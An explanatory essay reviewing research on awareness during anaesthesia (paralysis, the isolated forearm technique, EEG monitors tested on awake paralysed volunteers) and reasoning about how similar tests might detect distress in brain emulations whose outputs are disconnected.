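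Pandit, who led the audit, writes that psychological trauma occurred only in patients who had received a paralysing drug. The audit is weak evidence for "only", since it included just 11 cases without the drug. Some patients were harmed without reporting paralysis. Among patients who reported only sounds or touch, 25% had moderate or severe harm, compared with 51% of those who reported pain or paralysis. Most of the patients who reported only sounds or touch had probably received the drug too, since it was used in 93% of all cases.

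Patients' beliefs about the paralysis affected how distressed they were. Many did not know that it was deliberate or temporary, and concluded that they were dying or would never move again. One patient who did feel pain was not much troubled by being unable to move, because "you were supposed to be paralysed during the operation". Another patient's anaesthetist gave the paralysing drug too early by mistake, noticed at once and said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it". That patient had flashbacks for two or three days but little lasting harm. These are single cases, but the Royal College considered the pattern strong enough to recommend that anaesthetists speak to patients they suspect are aware.

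### Can blocking movement cause distress?

A paralysed patient who is aware cannot signal distress, and many patients later report that this inability was itself distressing. Blocking an output can therefore cause distress as well as hide it.

Pandit's theory of how this happens begins with what neuroscientists call an efference copy. When lower parts of the brain send a command to move, they also send a copy to the cortex, which compares it with the sensations the movement produces. If the two match, the cortex does nothing more, and the person may barely notice having moved. A mismatch means that something has gone wrong, and it rouses the cortex. Under light anaesthesia with full paralysis, surgery triggers commands to move, but the paralysed limbs cannot move. Pandit argues that the mismatch grows as the brain tries harder, until the patient wakes up in distress.

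If this is right, paralysing drugs help to cause awareness as well as making it unpleasant. There is little evidence that they help to cause it. Anaesthetists long believed the reverse, that paralysis calms the brain by reducing the signals coming back from the muscles. A simpler explanation for the higher rate of awareness among paralysed patients in NAP5 is that they cannot warn anyone by moving. Pandit acknowledges that critics could call the theory a convenient after-the-fact explanation that makes no testable prediction. The claim that paralysis distresses many people who are already awake does not depend on the theory.

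Extending either claim to an emulation is an inference, and it applies only if the emulation can have experiences. Disconnecting an emulation's motor neurons while still feeding it sensations from a motionless virtual body would resemble neuromuscular block, because the emulated brain would send motor commands and receive feedback that the body had not moved. An emulation with no body or bodily sensations is closer to a patient under a spinal anaesthetic, which blocks signals in both directions. Pandit notes that these patients are comfortable and somewhat sedated, which his theory attributes to the lack of any feedback to compare with motor commands. But they can also talk and know why their legs are numb, so their calm is poor evidence about an emulation that has lost every output and been told nothing.

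A developer who mutes an emulation to save effort might therefore cause distress as well as hide it. Pausing the computation would not cause distress in this way, because a paused emulation has no activity that could struggle.

### Save, reconnect and ask

Patients recover their outputs when the drug wears off. An emulation's outputs return only if somebody connects them, but in principle an investigator could do that and then hold the equivalent of a Brice interview. Nobody has tried it on an emulation. It might go as follows:

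1. Before the silent run begins, check that the emulation can hear questions and answer them through the readout.
2. During the silent run, play it some words or sounds and keep a record of them.
3. Save the complete state, including everything that changes as the emulation learns.
4. Start a copy from the saved state with the outputs connected.
5. Ask for the last thing it remembers before the silence, the first thing after it, and anything in between.
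6. Compare the answers with the record of what happened.

Some of this questioning would work better with emulations than it does with hospital patients. An investigator could ask the same questions of a second copy, saved before the silent run, which had not been through it. If that copy also described being trapped, the questions or the readout would be at fault. Anaesthetists have no such control for an individual patient. The investigator could also question two copies of the same state in different words, without the first interview affecting the second.

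The investigator could also save the emulation's state in the middle of the run and ask at once what is happening, which would catch experiences that would later be forgotten. The Royal College of Anaesthetists describes sedated volunteers who could hold a conversation and recognise a word from a few minutes before, but could not recall it once they were fully awake. An interview that relied on later memory might have to continue for simulated days, since most of Sandin's patients remembered nothing in the recovery unit.

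The procedure is hypothetical for now because it needs a subject with language, and no emulation of a human brain exists. It also needs a memory that works during the silent run and a readout that nobody has trained to give reassuring answers. If the emulation leaves out the slow changes in synapses that store memories, a denial means very little. The 2024 fly model keeps its synapse strengths fixed, so it could not store a memory in this way.

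An emulated fly or mouse can't be interviewed, but an investigator could reconnect the body and see whether the animal now avoids whatever was present during the silent run. Avoidance would show that the run had left a trace, but the trace might be only an implicit memory. The Royal College of Anaesthetists describes patients who heard the word "tractor" under anaesthesia and were later more likely to complete "tra-" with it, although they could not recall hearing it.

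Even a clear answer from a human emulation would leave doubts. An emulation that answered "no" might have forgotten the experience, as most patients who respond during anaesthesia do. If it answered "yes" and its account matched the recorded sounds, that would show it had processed and stored them, and any fear it described should be taken seriously. How far to believe that description would still depend on whether emulations can be conscious at all.

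Asking also means running the subject again. Unlike a patient, who will wake up anyway, the copy wakes only because the investigator wants an answer. If the silent run was terrible, the copy starts out having just been through it, and each further copy adds another subject in the same condition. Replaying the silent run from an earlier save would be worse, because it would repeat whatever happened. Early reassurance seems to have helped some NAP5 patients, which is a reason to tell the copy at once where it is and that it can now be heard. But if the investigator also explains what happened during the silence, they can no longer tell whether the copy remembers it.

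## The isolated forearm technique

An interview after surgery cannot identify a patient who was awake during the operation but forgot it. Someone has to ask her at the time, and she needs a way to answer. In 1977 the anaesthetist M. E. Tunstall gave women having caesarean sections under general anaesthesia a way to answer by keeping the paralysing drug out of one forearm. A woman who was awake could still move that hand when he spoke to her.

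Russell (1989) called the state the technique detects "conscious awareness with amnesia" and thought that only sophisticated psychological tests or hypnosis might reveal it afterwards.

Pandit describes how Tunstall kept one patient largely awake but paralysed and "conversed" with her throughout the surgery. She replied with the one hand she could still move. Pandit adds that nobody would now consider this wise or even ethical.

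### The procedure

The University of Auckland's protocol for a recent trial goes roughly like this:

1. The patient practises the commands while awake. The trial accepts only people who can follow them.
2. After giving the anaesthetic, staff inflate a blood-pressure cuff on one arm to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure, the peak pressure of each heartbeat. Blood can no longer reach the hand.
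3. The paralysing drug goes into a vein in the other arm and spreads to every muscle except those beyond the cuff.
4. Within ten seconds of the breathing tube passing the vocal cords, a researcher says the patient's name and asks her to squeeze.
5. If the hand moves, the researcher gives further commands, because a single squeeze could be a chance twitch.
6. The researcher asks her to squeeze twice if she has pain.
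7. A nerve stimulator makes the hand twitch, to confirm that the drug has not paralysed it. Without this check, a still hand might only mean that the cuff had leaked.
8. After 20 minutes staff release the cuff, because the hand needs blood.

Critics thought the technique was unsuitable for long operations because the cuff cuts off blood flow to the forearm. Russell and Wang (1995), in *Memory of intraoperative events*, replied that staff can release the cuff after 20 minutes and reinflate it only if the patient needs more of the paralysing drug. By then, the drug has bound to muscles elsewhere or left the bloodstream, so the returning blood does not paralyse the hand. Staff can repeat this for as long as the operation lasts.

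### How many patients respond

For *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Robert Sanders and colleagues tested 260 adults at six sites during routine practice. Twelve (4.6%) responded after intubation (the insertion of the breathing tube), and five of those squeezed again to report pain. The team later questioned 253 of the patients, and none remembered anything from the operation. Because only twelve patients responded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

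Half of the responders showed bodily signs of stress, compared with 2.4% of the other patients. An anaesthetist who relied on those signs would have missed the other half of the responders.

Responders were younger on average (39 against 51), and the rate among patients under 40 was about 11%. The next study, *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues, 2022), therefore tested people aged 18 to 40, of whom 338 completed the study. Again, 11% responded (31 of 232 women and 6 of 106 men). Nearly half of the responders also signalled pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). Nobody remembered the commands, although one person clearly recalled the surgery.

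The university's statement also overstates the result by saying that women were three times as likely to respond. The rates were 13% for women and 6% for men, so women were a little over twice as likely. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.7, but with only six male responders the true value could be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.6.

A squeeze after a command might have nothing to do with the words, so Lennertz and colleagues also read out nonsense. Thirteen people responded to a command but not to nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words made no difference, these 17 people should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would come up about 5% of the time, so the words probably did matter. But since four people moved only after nonsense, perhaps four of the thirteen would have moved whatever the command said.

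Older studies found much higher rates. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies of adults, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded. Without the 260 patients from 2017, the figure is 381 of 871 (44%).

### Why the rates differ so widely

Hardly any of the individual studies found a response rate close to the 35% average. The 22 studies tested 34 combinations of drugs. None of the 68 patients given one combination responded, while 47 of the 50 given another did.

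The dose explains some of this. *Making brain monitoring routine*, a review of brain monitors in anaesthesia, points out that forearm studies often used deliberately low doses. In an extreme case, 23 of 32 patients responded under a mixture of a sedative and a strong painkiller, and the investigators called the result "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia. But dose is hard to judge from a published description. Linassi and colleagues had two anaesthetists rate each combination as light or adequate without seeing the results. The anaesthetists rated the combination under which 47 of 50 patients responded as adequate, and response rates were not significantly higher under light anaesthesia.

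Response rates also vary with the type of operation. Women having caesarean sections made up 385 of the 1,131 patients but 202 of the 393 responders. In one caesarean study, 29 of 30 women responded early in the anaesthetic, and none responded later.

Timing probably accounts for much of that pattern. A single injected dose can begin to wear off while the anaesthetist waits for the paralysing drug to work and then inserts the tube. In the 2017 study, patients who breathed an anaesthetic gas before intubation had about a fifth of the other patients' odds of responding. Lennertz and colleagues found that continuous anaesthesia before intubation more than halved the odds. Researchers who keep asking during surgery also give each patient more chances to respond than those who stop after intubation.

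In the pooled data, older patients and those who had taken a sedative beforehand responded less often. During the main part of the operation, 45% of patients on intravenous anaesthetics responded, compared with 26% on inhaled ones. Only seven of the 22 studies were randomised trials, so these were mostly comparisons between different studies, and other differences could explain the results.

For an ordinary patient today, 5% is a better guess at the response rate than 35%, or about 10% if the patient is young. The 5% figure covers only the minutes after intubation, and the 2017 team called their own figure conservative.

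### Responding and then forgetting

The older studies show that some responders later remember something, though the two recent ones might suggest that none do. In one older study, all twelve patients responded and four later recalled something. Linassi and colleagues found explicit recall in 30 of the 485 patients with recall data. Even if all 30 were among the 203 responders in that group, 173 responders (85%) remembered nothing.

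Five of the 30 are doubtful because they come from a study in which nobody responded and whose title includes the phrase "absence of memory". Leaving them out makes forgetting look slightly more common.

Experiments on mice suggest how a drug can block memory without blocking responses. Etomidate, an intravenous anaesthetic, acts partly through receptors that contain a component called α5, and it weakens the changes in hippocampal synapses that help store memories. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* reviews experiments on mice that lacked this component. Etomidate sedated them as much as it did normal mice, but it did not impair their memory. Sedation and amnesia can therefore have partly separate causes, at least with this drug.

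### What a squeeze means

Linassi and colleagues call the technique the gold standard for detecting consciousness in paralysed patients, and Nilsen and colleagues take a response to show that the patient is conscious enough for some voluntary action. *Making brain monitoring routine* attributes movement during surgery, such as a jerk at the first incision, largely to spinal reflexes, whereas following a command to squeeze requires the cortex. What patients who respond experience is still an open question, according to the same review, and no hospital in the world uses the technique routinely.

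Brain scans fit the view that responders are processing speech, but they add little evidence for it. Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024), in *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, anaesthetised 25 healthy volunteers and paralysed everything except one forearm. After a painful stimulus, ten of them answered questions with the free hand. These responders had stronger links between the brain's hearing and movement networks, which could reflect consciousness or just the brain activity needed to hear a question and move a hand. The team also adjusted the propofol dose for each volunteer, so dose may explain part of the difference.

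In 2015 Pandit, Russell and Wang debated whether all responses mean the same thing. Pandit proposed a scale from no movement to movement that the patient initiates to alert someone. He argued that many patients are in an intermediate state he called "dysanaesthesia", partly awake but impaired enough for surgery to go ahead. Russell and Wang replied that the categories are not so distinct and that the technique prevents higher levels of response. They recommended treating any response as a warning, since an anaesthetist who dismisses one might leave a patient awake.

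Their advice makes sense in an operating theatre, where a false alarm usually means giving a little extra anaesthetic, while a missed case can leave the patient with years of nightmares. But it doesn't settle what the patient is experiencing. Someone who squeezes twice for pain may be fully aware of where she is, or only dimly aware of a voice and pain, and either could be distressing.

### Pandit's four patterns

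Pandit's later paper concentrates on when patients move rather than on what the movement means. He describes four patterns:

| Patient's condition | Moves unprompted | Moves on command | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep anaesthesia | No | No | No awareness |
| Light anaesthesia, fully paralysed | Tries but cannot | Cannot | Sometimes traumatic memories |
| Light anaesthesia, not paralysed | Often | Never | Awareness very rare and not traumatic |
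| Light anaesthesia, one forearm free | Rarely | Often | Little or no recall, no trauma |

In the forearm studies that Pandit reviewed, only 11% of patients moved without being asked, and those movements were random jerks. Many people expect an aware patient to move unprompted, and Rimbert, Lelarge and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Motor Cerebral Activity After Median Nerve Stimulation During General Anesthesia*, plan a new monitor on the assumption that the patient's first reflex is to move. Patients who remember awareness do often describe trying to move, as in the UK audit, but they may have been more alert than the typical responder, who forgets the episode.

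The last two rows show the strangest contrast, because patients with one free hand will squeeze it on request but unparalysed patients don't respond to the same request. Pandit cites two trials in which researchers gave commands to 300 unparalysed patients under fairly light anaesthesia. None obeyed, although 24 of 100 patients in one of the trials moved during surgery.

Pandit explains this with the efference-copy hypothesis, in which the cortex becomes alert when the body fails to carry out a movement command. With only one forearm free, most of the body fails to respond, and this mismatch rouses the cortex enough for the patient to understand speech. When she squeezes, her hand carries out the command, and her arousal rises no further. An unparalysed patient who jerks at the incision has already carried out her command, so her cortex is not roused and she doesn't take in what is said to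 her.

### Does the evidence support the hypothesis?

The contrast between the two groups is too large to be chance. If none of 300 patients responds, the true rate is probably below 1%, well under the 4.6% in the 2017 study. But the groups differed in more than paralysis. The unparalysed patients breathed for themselves, typically through a device that sits above the vocal cords, whereas patients in the recent forearm studies were questioned just after a tube had been passed between their vocal cords. Intubation is a strong stimulus and could have woken some patients by itself. Pandit also concedes that forearm patients know beforehand that they will be asked to squeeze, and that this might explain the difference.

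Unparalysed people can understand and obey commands while they have the anaesthetic propofol in their blood. Many of the volunteers studied by Kantonen and colleagues kept pressing handles on request at drug levels similar to those of the men who had stopped. The volunteers were sedated rather than undergoing surgery, so their responses don't refute Pandit's claim about surgical patients.

The hypothesis does not easily explain why the free arm stays still. If surgery makes the brain order the whole body to move, the one limb that still works should jerk, as it does in patients who have not had the paralysing drug. Pandit replies that researchers give commands so often that there is little time for other movements, and that patients left alone would probably move now and then. Elsewhere in the same paper, he describes a forearm patient who lies still when undisturbed and moves only on command.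 Both may be true, since patients differ, but his explanation weakens the contrast on which his theory rests.

This reply also yields a testable prediction, which Pandit says the theory lacks. Researchers could leave gaps of several minutes between commands and count the movements. In a stronger test, they would give two groups of patients the same anaesthetic and preparation, put a cuff on one arm of each patient, and paralyse only one group. If Pandit is right, more patients in the paralysed group should obey commands after the same stimulus.

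The stillness may have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve paralysis. *Time rescaling reproduces EEG behavior during transition from propofol anesthesia-induced unconsciousness*, a study of patients under propofol, raises the possibility that an anaesthetic can leave people conscious while suppressing the frontal lobes, which help to start actions. Such patients might follow commands but otherwise do nothing. This wouldn't explain why unparalysed patients ignore commands, and the study could not distinguish such a state from unconsciousness.

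### Keeping one channel open in an emulation

Nobody has tried this technique on an emulation, so everything that follows is an inference from patients. A developer who has to disconnect an emulation's outputs could leave one working so that the emulation can answer questions. Waiting for it to signal unprompted would not be enough, because most forearm patients would not have done so.

The best channel is one the emulation has already used, such as the simulated motor neurons of one hand. A fixed rule should turn their activity into a button press. If a programmer adjusted the rule during the test, the adjustments themselves could produce the right answers. The hand should also send sensations back, so the emulation can feel whether the hand has moved. A simulated hand needs no blood supply, so the channel can stay open for the whole run.

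Here is a protocol for a hypothetical human emulation that understands English and has two buttons, left and right:

1. Before the silent run, the emulation practises pressing whichever button the investigator names. The investigator notes how long it takes.
2. During the run, a computer tosses a virtual coin for each command and plays "press left" or "press right".
3. The computer allows more time for each answer than the emulation needed in practice.
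4. Five correct answers out of five count as a response.
5. The computer also plays nonsense in the same voice and records any presses.
6. If the emulation responds, the investigator asks whether it is distressed. Left means yes and right means no, or the reverse, and a coin decides which each time.
7. If the emulation reports distress, the investigator pauses the run.

An output that has nothing to do with the commands has a one-in-two chance of matching each of them. The chance of matching all five is

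(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

This holds even if the output favours one button, as long as the coin is fair and nothing about the toss leaks into the output. A channel stuck on "left" passes only when all five tosses come up left, which also happens once in 32 rounds.

One round in 32 sounds safe until the investigator repeats the test. Over 20 rounds, the chance that a random output passes at least once is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47%. A stricter rule reduces false alarms, but it can also fail a conscious subject who is drowsy and makes mistakes. Suppose that such a subject gets 80% of the commands right:

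| Rule for passing | Random output passes | Drowsy subject passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right out of 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 10 right out of 10 | 0.1% | 11% |
| At least 16 right out of 20 | 0.6% | 63% |

The last rule does better than five out of five on both measures because it uses more questions and allows some errors. It still misses more than a third of drowsy subjects, and a random output would have about an 11% chance of passing at least once in 20 rounds.

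Two buttons also improve on the clinical question about pain. A patient who doesn't squeeze twice may have no pain, or she may have stopped following the instructions. An emulation that feels fine can press the button for "no", so the investigator doesn't have to treat silence as that answer. The investigator should ask several times, because a single press could be random. Five random presses would all agree in one series out of 16.

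A speech-recognition program connected directly to the buttons would also score five out of five. To rule this out, the investigator could cut the link between the simulated brain and the hand. If the correct presses stop, the commands were passing through the emulation. That would be good evidence that the emulation understood them, but not proof that it felt anything.

The open channel might also change the state the investigator wants to measure. Pandit reports no later anxiety in forearm patients and attributes this to the hand that still works. If he is right, an emulation with one working hand could be calmer than the same emulation with none. A reassuring answer would then be weak evidence about runs in which the developer had disconnected everything, though it would be a reason to leave the hand connected.

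### When there is no response

Pandit claims that a patient who neither moves nor responds to repeated commands is "assuredly" well anaesthetised, however low the dose. This is too confident even for the patients. Linassi and colleagues warn that someone with a weak forearm, or with the cuff on her non-dominant arm, may hear the command and fail to squeeze. An emulation could stay silent for these reasons and several others:

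| Reason for silence | Possible check in an emulation |
|---|---|
| The command never arrives | Confirm that speech changes activity in the simulated hearing pathway |
| The subject has no language | Use a signal and a response that it learned beforehand |
| The hand does not work | Stimulate its simulated motor neurons and see whether the button moves |
| The subject cannot hold the instruction in mind | Use shorter commands and repeat them |
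| The subject has no motivation to answer | No reliable check |
| The subject is conscious but disconnected | No check that uses commands |

Some of these problems are easier to solve in software than in a hospital. The motor neuron test serves the same purpose as the anaesthetist's nerve stimulator, and an investigator can repeat it before every command.

Language is a bigger obstacle. The Auckland protocol excludes patients who cannot communicate in English, which would rule out every emulated mouse or fly. An investigator might train an emulated mouse to press a lever at one tone and turn a wheel at another, then play the tones during the silent run. A correct response would show that the mouse could still hear and act, but not whether it was in distress, because the task gives it no way to report distress.

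Lack of motivation is difficult to rule out because it leaves the rest of the system intact. An emulation with suppressed frontal lobes might understand every word but never start to move. A frightened emulation might not want to cooperate with the person who had disconnected it.

A subject who is dreaming cannot take in commands, and many of the unresponsive volunteers in *Foundations of Human Consciousness* seem to have been dreaming. A dreaming emulation could have a nightmare through twenty rounds of questions and never press a button.

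## Brain measures tested on awake, paralysed volunteers

A dreaming patient cannot follow commands, and a completely paralysed one cannot move a hand to respond. A measure taken directly from the brain would not require a response, but to test one, researchers need people whose true state they already know. A few teams have recruited healthy volunteers who agreed to take a paralysing drug while fully awake, so any reading that classes them as unconscious is wrong.

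### Monitors that mistake paralysis for anaesthesia

One widely used depth-of-anaesthesia monitor gives a number from 0 to 100 called the bispectral index. Values below 60 are supposed to indicate anaesthesia. In 2003 Messner and colleagues paralysed awake volunteers and saw the index fall to levels that suggested deep sedation or anaesthesia.

Another team repeated the experiment in 2015 with newer monitors. They gave ten awake volunteers the paralysing drugs suxamethonium and rocuronium, and communicated with them through the isolated forearm technique. The index first dropped to about 80, then fell sharply several minutes later, to as low as 44 according to Pandit. In some volunteers it stayed below 60 for several minutes, and it recovered only after they could move again. The two drugs block muscles in different ways but had similar effects on the index, so the paralysis itself is the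 likely cause.

Researchers can test other monitors without paralysing anyone again by playing old recordings into them. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery used recordings from awake, paralysed people to test the Conox monitor in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (2025). The monitor's index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42% of its values during paralysis were below 60. The same team had already tested the GE Entropy monitor in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (2023). That monitor also needed muscle activity to give correct values in awake people, and it gave different results when they played it the same recording more than once.

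Sources disagree about why this happens. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* (Halder, Juel and colleagues, 2026) states that the bispectral index and the Entropy monitor explicitly include muscle activity in their calculations. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, a blog post on anaesthesia, casts doubt on this. It cites a 2023 attempt to reverse-engineer the bispectral index, which found no sign that the algorithm was designed to use muscle activity. But muscle and brain signals overlap in frequency, so muscle activity could still raise the index. The danger for a paralysed patient is the same in either case.

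### An experiment with three states

Besides the brain measures used in commercial monitors, researchers have proposed hundreds of others as markers of consciousness. They usually test these by comparing awake people with people who are asleep or anaesthetised. Awake people also have more muscle activity, so a measure could pass this test by detecting that alone.

Halder and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports* in May 2026, added a state that separates the two:

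| State | Conscious? | Muscles active? |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and able to move | Yes | Yes |
| Awake and paralysed | Yes | No |
| Sedated and paralysed | Presumably not | No |

A good measure should stay the same when an awake person becomes paralysed, and change when a paralysed person becomes sedated.

The recordings came from an Australian laboratory, which had made them between 2006 and 2008 for other purposes. Ten people volunteered, but four could not tolerate a breathing device in the throat while awake. The remaining six, five men and a woman aged 40 to 73, went through these steps:

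1. The volunteer rested with eyes closed while electrodes across the scalp recorded the EEG, the brain's electrical activity.
2. Staff set up the isolated forearm technique and injected a paralysing drug. The volunteer could still signal with one hand for up to 18 minutes.
3. Staff released the cuff, and the volunteer could no longer respond at all.
4. Staff gave propofol, and the team used a recording that began four minutes after the first dose.

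The team cut two minutes of recording from each state into 47 overlapping five-second segments. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell "aware" segments from "unaware" ones. The training data came from five volunteers and covered only the two states that researchers normally compare: awake and able to move, and sedated and paralysed. The team tested the classifier on all three states in the sixth volunteer, then repeated the process until each volunteer had been the test case.

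### Lempel-Ziv complexity

One measure was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which describes how hard a signal is to predict from its own past. In a common version, researchers turn the signal into a string of 1s for high values and 0s for low ones. They read the string from left to right and cut it into pieces, ending each piece at the first digit that breaks a pattern copied from earlier in the string.

Take two strings of 16 digits:

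0101010101010101 → 0 | 1 | 01010101010101

0001101001000101 → 0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101

The regular string has three pieces, because every digit after the first two repeats the digit two places back. The irregular string has six pieces. In the second, the two zeros copy what came before and the 1 breaks the pattern. The sixth piece ends only because the string ends.

Researchers usually divide the count by the count for a shuffled version of the same string, so a result near 1 means the signal is about as unpredictable as a random one. Propofol lowers the score by making the brain's rhythms slower and more regular, but irregular bursts from face and scalp muscles raise it.

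### What the classifiers got right and wrong

In the usual comparison, complexity looked almost perfect. It failed completely on people who were awake and paralysed. Halder and colleagues report these results for the main measures:

| Measure | Awake, able to move: labelled aware | Awake, paralysed: labelled aware | Sedated, paralysed: labelled unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity, all frequencies | 98% | 0% | 100% |
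| Gamma power (26–45 Hz) | 100% | 1% | 96% |
| Spectral slope, 20–40 Hz | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| Connectivity (8–12 Hz) | 85% | 20% | 94% |
| Beta power (13–26 Hz) | 99% | 33% | 96% |
| Spectral slope, 1–20 Hz | 89% | 80% | 96% |
| Theta power (3.5–8 Hz) | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Alpha power (8–13 Hz) | 98% | 93% | 93% |

Power is the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies, and spectral slope is how quickly that strength falls as frequency rises. The connectivity measure estimates how strongly activity at one electrode influences activity at the others.

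The average values show how complexity went wrong. It was 0.84 when the volunteers were awake and could move, 0.62 when they were awake and paralysed, and 0.55 when they were sedated. About three-quarters of the total fall therefore came with the paralysis, before anyone had received propofol. A classifier that draws its line halfway between 0.84 and 0.55 will put 0.62 on the unconscious side. (One sentence in the paper says that complexity rose between the last two states in every volunteer, which contradicts these averages.)

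Adding examples of the awake, paralysed state to the training data did not remove the error. The features of that state seem to overlap too much with those of sedation.

### Six volunteers and one drug

The 95% confidence intervals are very wide. The share of awake, paralysed segments that the classifier recognised could be anywhere from 44% to 97% for alpha power, and from 0% to 39% for complexity. These ranges match what a standard formula gives for five people out of six and for none out of six. Counting people rather than segments is sensible, because 47 overlapping segments from one person are not independent tests.

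The failures are still more convincing than the successes. Even at the top of its range, complexity would miss three out of five awake segments, and it fell in all six volunteers when they were paralysed. Those volunteers were clearly conscious, since they could signal with a hand.

Alpha power's success also depends on whether the volunteers were unconscious when sedated, which is less certain. The dose suited deep sedation rather than surgery, and one volunteer needed more propofol because he seemed inadequately sedated. None of the six could have responded, because staff had released the cuff. They remembered nothing afterwards, but propofol impairs memory. If some of them were dreaming, as some of Kantonen's unresponsive volunteers were, alpha power detected sedation rather than unconsciousness.

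It may even have detected propofol in particular. Propofol typically strengthens alpha rhythms at the front of the head, but about 4% of patients on sevoflurane or desflurane show no alpha rhythm, and ketamine changes its frequency. Halder and colleagues see no obvious theoretical reason why alpha should matter for awareness and advise against generalising from their result.

The team explored 55 measures. The best relied on power between 1 and 20 Hz and classified about 95% of segments correctly. With so many measures and so few volunteers, at least one was likely to do well by chance, so this result needs testing on new volunteers. Complexity did better when the team restricted it to beta frequencies, where it correctly classified 64% of awake, paralysed segments, with an interval from 19% to 81%. The error rate of a complexity measure therefore depends on which frequencies it includes.

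The team suggests trying measures that give the brain a task or a stimulus. One stimulus-based measure, the perturbational complexity index, measures the brain's response to magnetic pulses, but it needs about a hundred of them and is too slow to warn an anaesthetist promptly. In *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015) used a task instead, looking for signs that awake, paralysed volunteers were trying to move.

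### Is the muscle signal the whole explanation?

Halder and colleagues blame electrical contamination from muscles. The pattern on the scalp supports this explanation, because complexity fell most at the outer electrodes, which sit closest to large muscles. The measures that did worst also relied on high frequencies, where muscle signals are strong.

Some results fit this explanation less well. Theta power changed when the volunteers became paralysed, although muscles contribute little at such low frequencies, and the change was in the opposite direction to the one under sedation. The connectivity measure used only 8 to 12 Hz. Some of the same researchers had developed it earlier and chosen slow frequencies hoping to avoid muscle signals, yet it correctly classified only a fifth of the segments recorded while volunteers were awake and paralysed.

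Paralysis might therefore change brain activity as well as what the electrodes pick up. Pandit's hypothesis and the older view he rejects both imply this, so a measure's readings could reflect altered feedback from the body.

A randomised trial gives some support to this idea. In *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, Jin, Baik and colleagues (2021) describe giving 40 patients having general anaesthesia either a paralysing drug or saline while they were sedated. The drug lowered phase lag entropy, a measure of how varied the timing is between brain signals. Forehead muscle activity fell by a similar amount after saline, so contamination from those muscles cannot easily explain the difference. The effect also depended on how conscious the patients were, and once they were fully anaesthetised, muscle activity had no effect on phase lag entropy or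 the bispectral index. This is one trial of a different measure, so it makes an effect of feedback plausible but does not show that it occurred in Halder's volunteers.

### What changes in an emulation

Nobody has tried these measures on an emulation, so the rest is inference. Muscle activity should no longer contaminate the recording, because an investigator can read the simulated neurons directly instead of through scalp electrodes.

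The usual comparison would have the same flaw in emulations. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to distinguish an emulation that is walking and talking from the same emulation under a simulated anaesthetic. The anaesthetised version may lack experience, but it also sends fewer motor commands and receives no sensory feedback from movement. The classifier could learn any of these differences and score perfectly in training. It might then label an emulation "unaware" just because its outputs were missing. Comparing a working emulation with one that is switched off would be even worse, because the switched-off one has no activity and almost any measure would separate them.

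How the developer removes the outputs also matters. If the simulated motor neurons keep firing but their signals no longer reach the virtual arm, the brain in a deterministic simulation carries on exactly as before until its feedback changes. Any change in the measure must then come from that feedback, such as the sensation of an arm that stays still. If the developer instead silences or deletes the motor neurons, the measure could also fall because the network itself has changed.

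### A crossed test

Halder's experiment had no volunteers who were sedated but not paralysed. With an emulation, an investigator could fill this gap by starting four copies from the same saved state. Two would run with their outputs connected, one with a simulated anaesthetic and one without. The other two would run without outputs, again with and without the anaesthetic. The investigator would calculate the same measure for all four:

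| No anaesthetic, outputs on | No anaesthetic, outputs off | Anaesthetic, outputs on | Anaesthetic, outputs off | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Low | The measure follows the anaesthetic and ignores the outputs |
| High | Low | High | Low | It follows only the outputs or the feedback they bring |
| High | Low | Low | Low | It would miss an awake emulation with no outputs |
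| High | Middling | Middling | Low | Both matter, so connected and disconnected runs need separate thresholds |
| High | High | High | Low | Working outputs can hide the effect of the anaesthetic |
| Same | Same | Same | Same | It detects neither |

Only the first pattern would justify using one threshold for every run. Lempel-Ziv complexity in Halder's volunteers could fit the second, third or fourth pattern, and telling them apart would require measurements from the missing state.

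A measure that only counted motor commands could also produce the first pattern. It would stay high in an awake emulation whose disconnected motor neurons kept firing, and fall under the anaesthetic. To catch this, the investigator should also test an awake, connected emulation that has agreed to sit still. If the measure falls then, it is probably tracking motor commands.

To separate the effects of motor activity and feedback, the investigator could also silence the motor neurons and play the emulation the bodily sensations recorded during a connected run. If the measure recovers, it depended on that feedback. The investigator should also repeat the whole test with a simulated anaesthetic that works differently, such as ketamine, because a measure might reflect an effect on the network specific to one drug, as alpha power may have with propofol.

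The six volunteers all went through the states in the same order, so tiredness or the time since an earlier drug could have affected the later recordings. Copies of an emulation would avoid this problem because they can all start from the same moment. But a thousand copies of one emulation would still be a sample of one brain, as were the 47 segments from one volunteer.

The harder problem is that emulations, unlike the volunteers, are not accepted as conscious, and nobody has shown that a simulated anaesthetic would remove any experience they had. The crossed test could therefore reveal that a measure tracks outputs, but if a measure passed, the test would show only that it tracks the anaesthetic.

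The test itself might also cause distress, because it requires the investigator to keep an emulation awake with no way to respond. The human volunteers had agreed to the experiment, knew that the paralysis would end, and could signal with one hand for most of their time awake and paralysed. An investigator could give a human emulation similar protection by explaining the test beforehand, keeping the silent run short, and leaving a stop button connected until the last part of the run.

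## Command following read from the brain after severe injury

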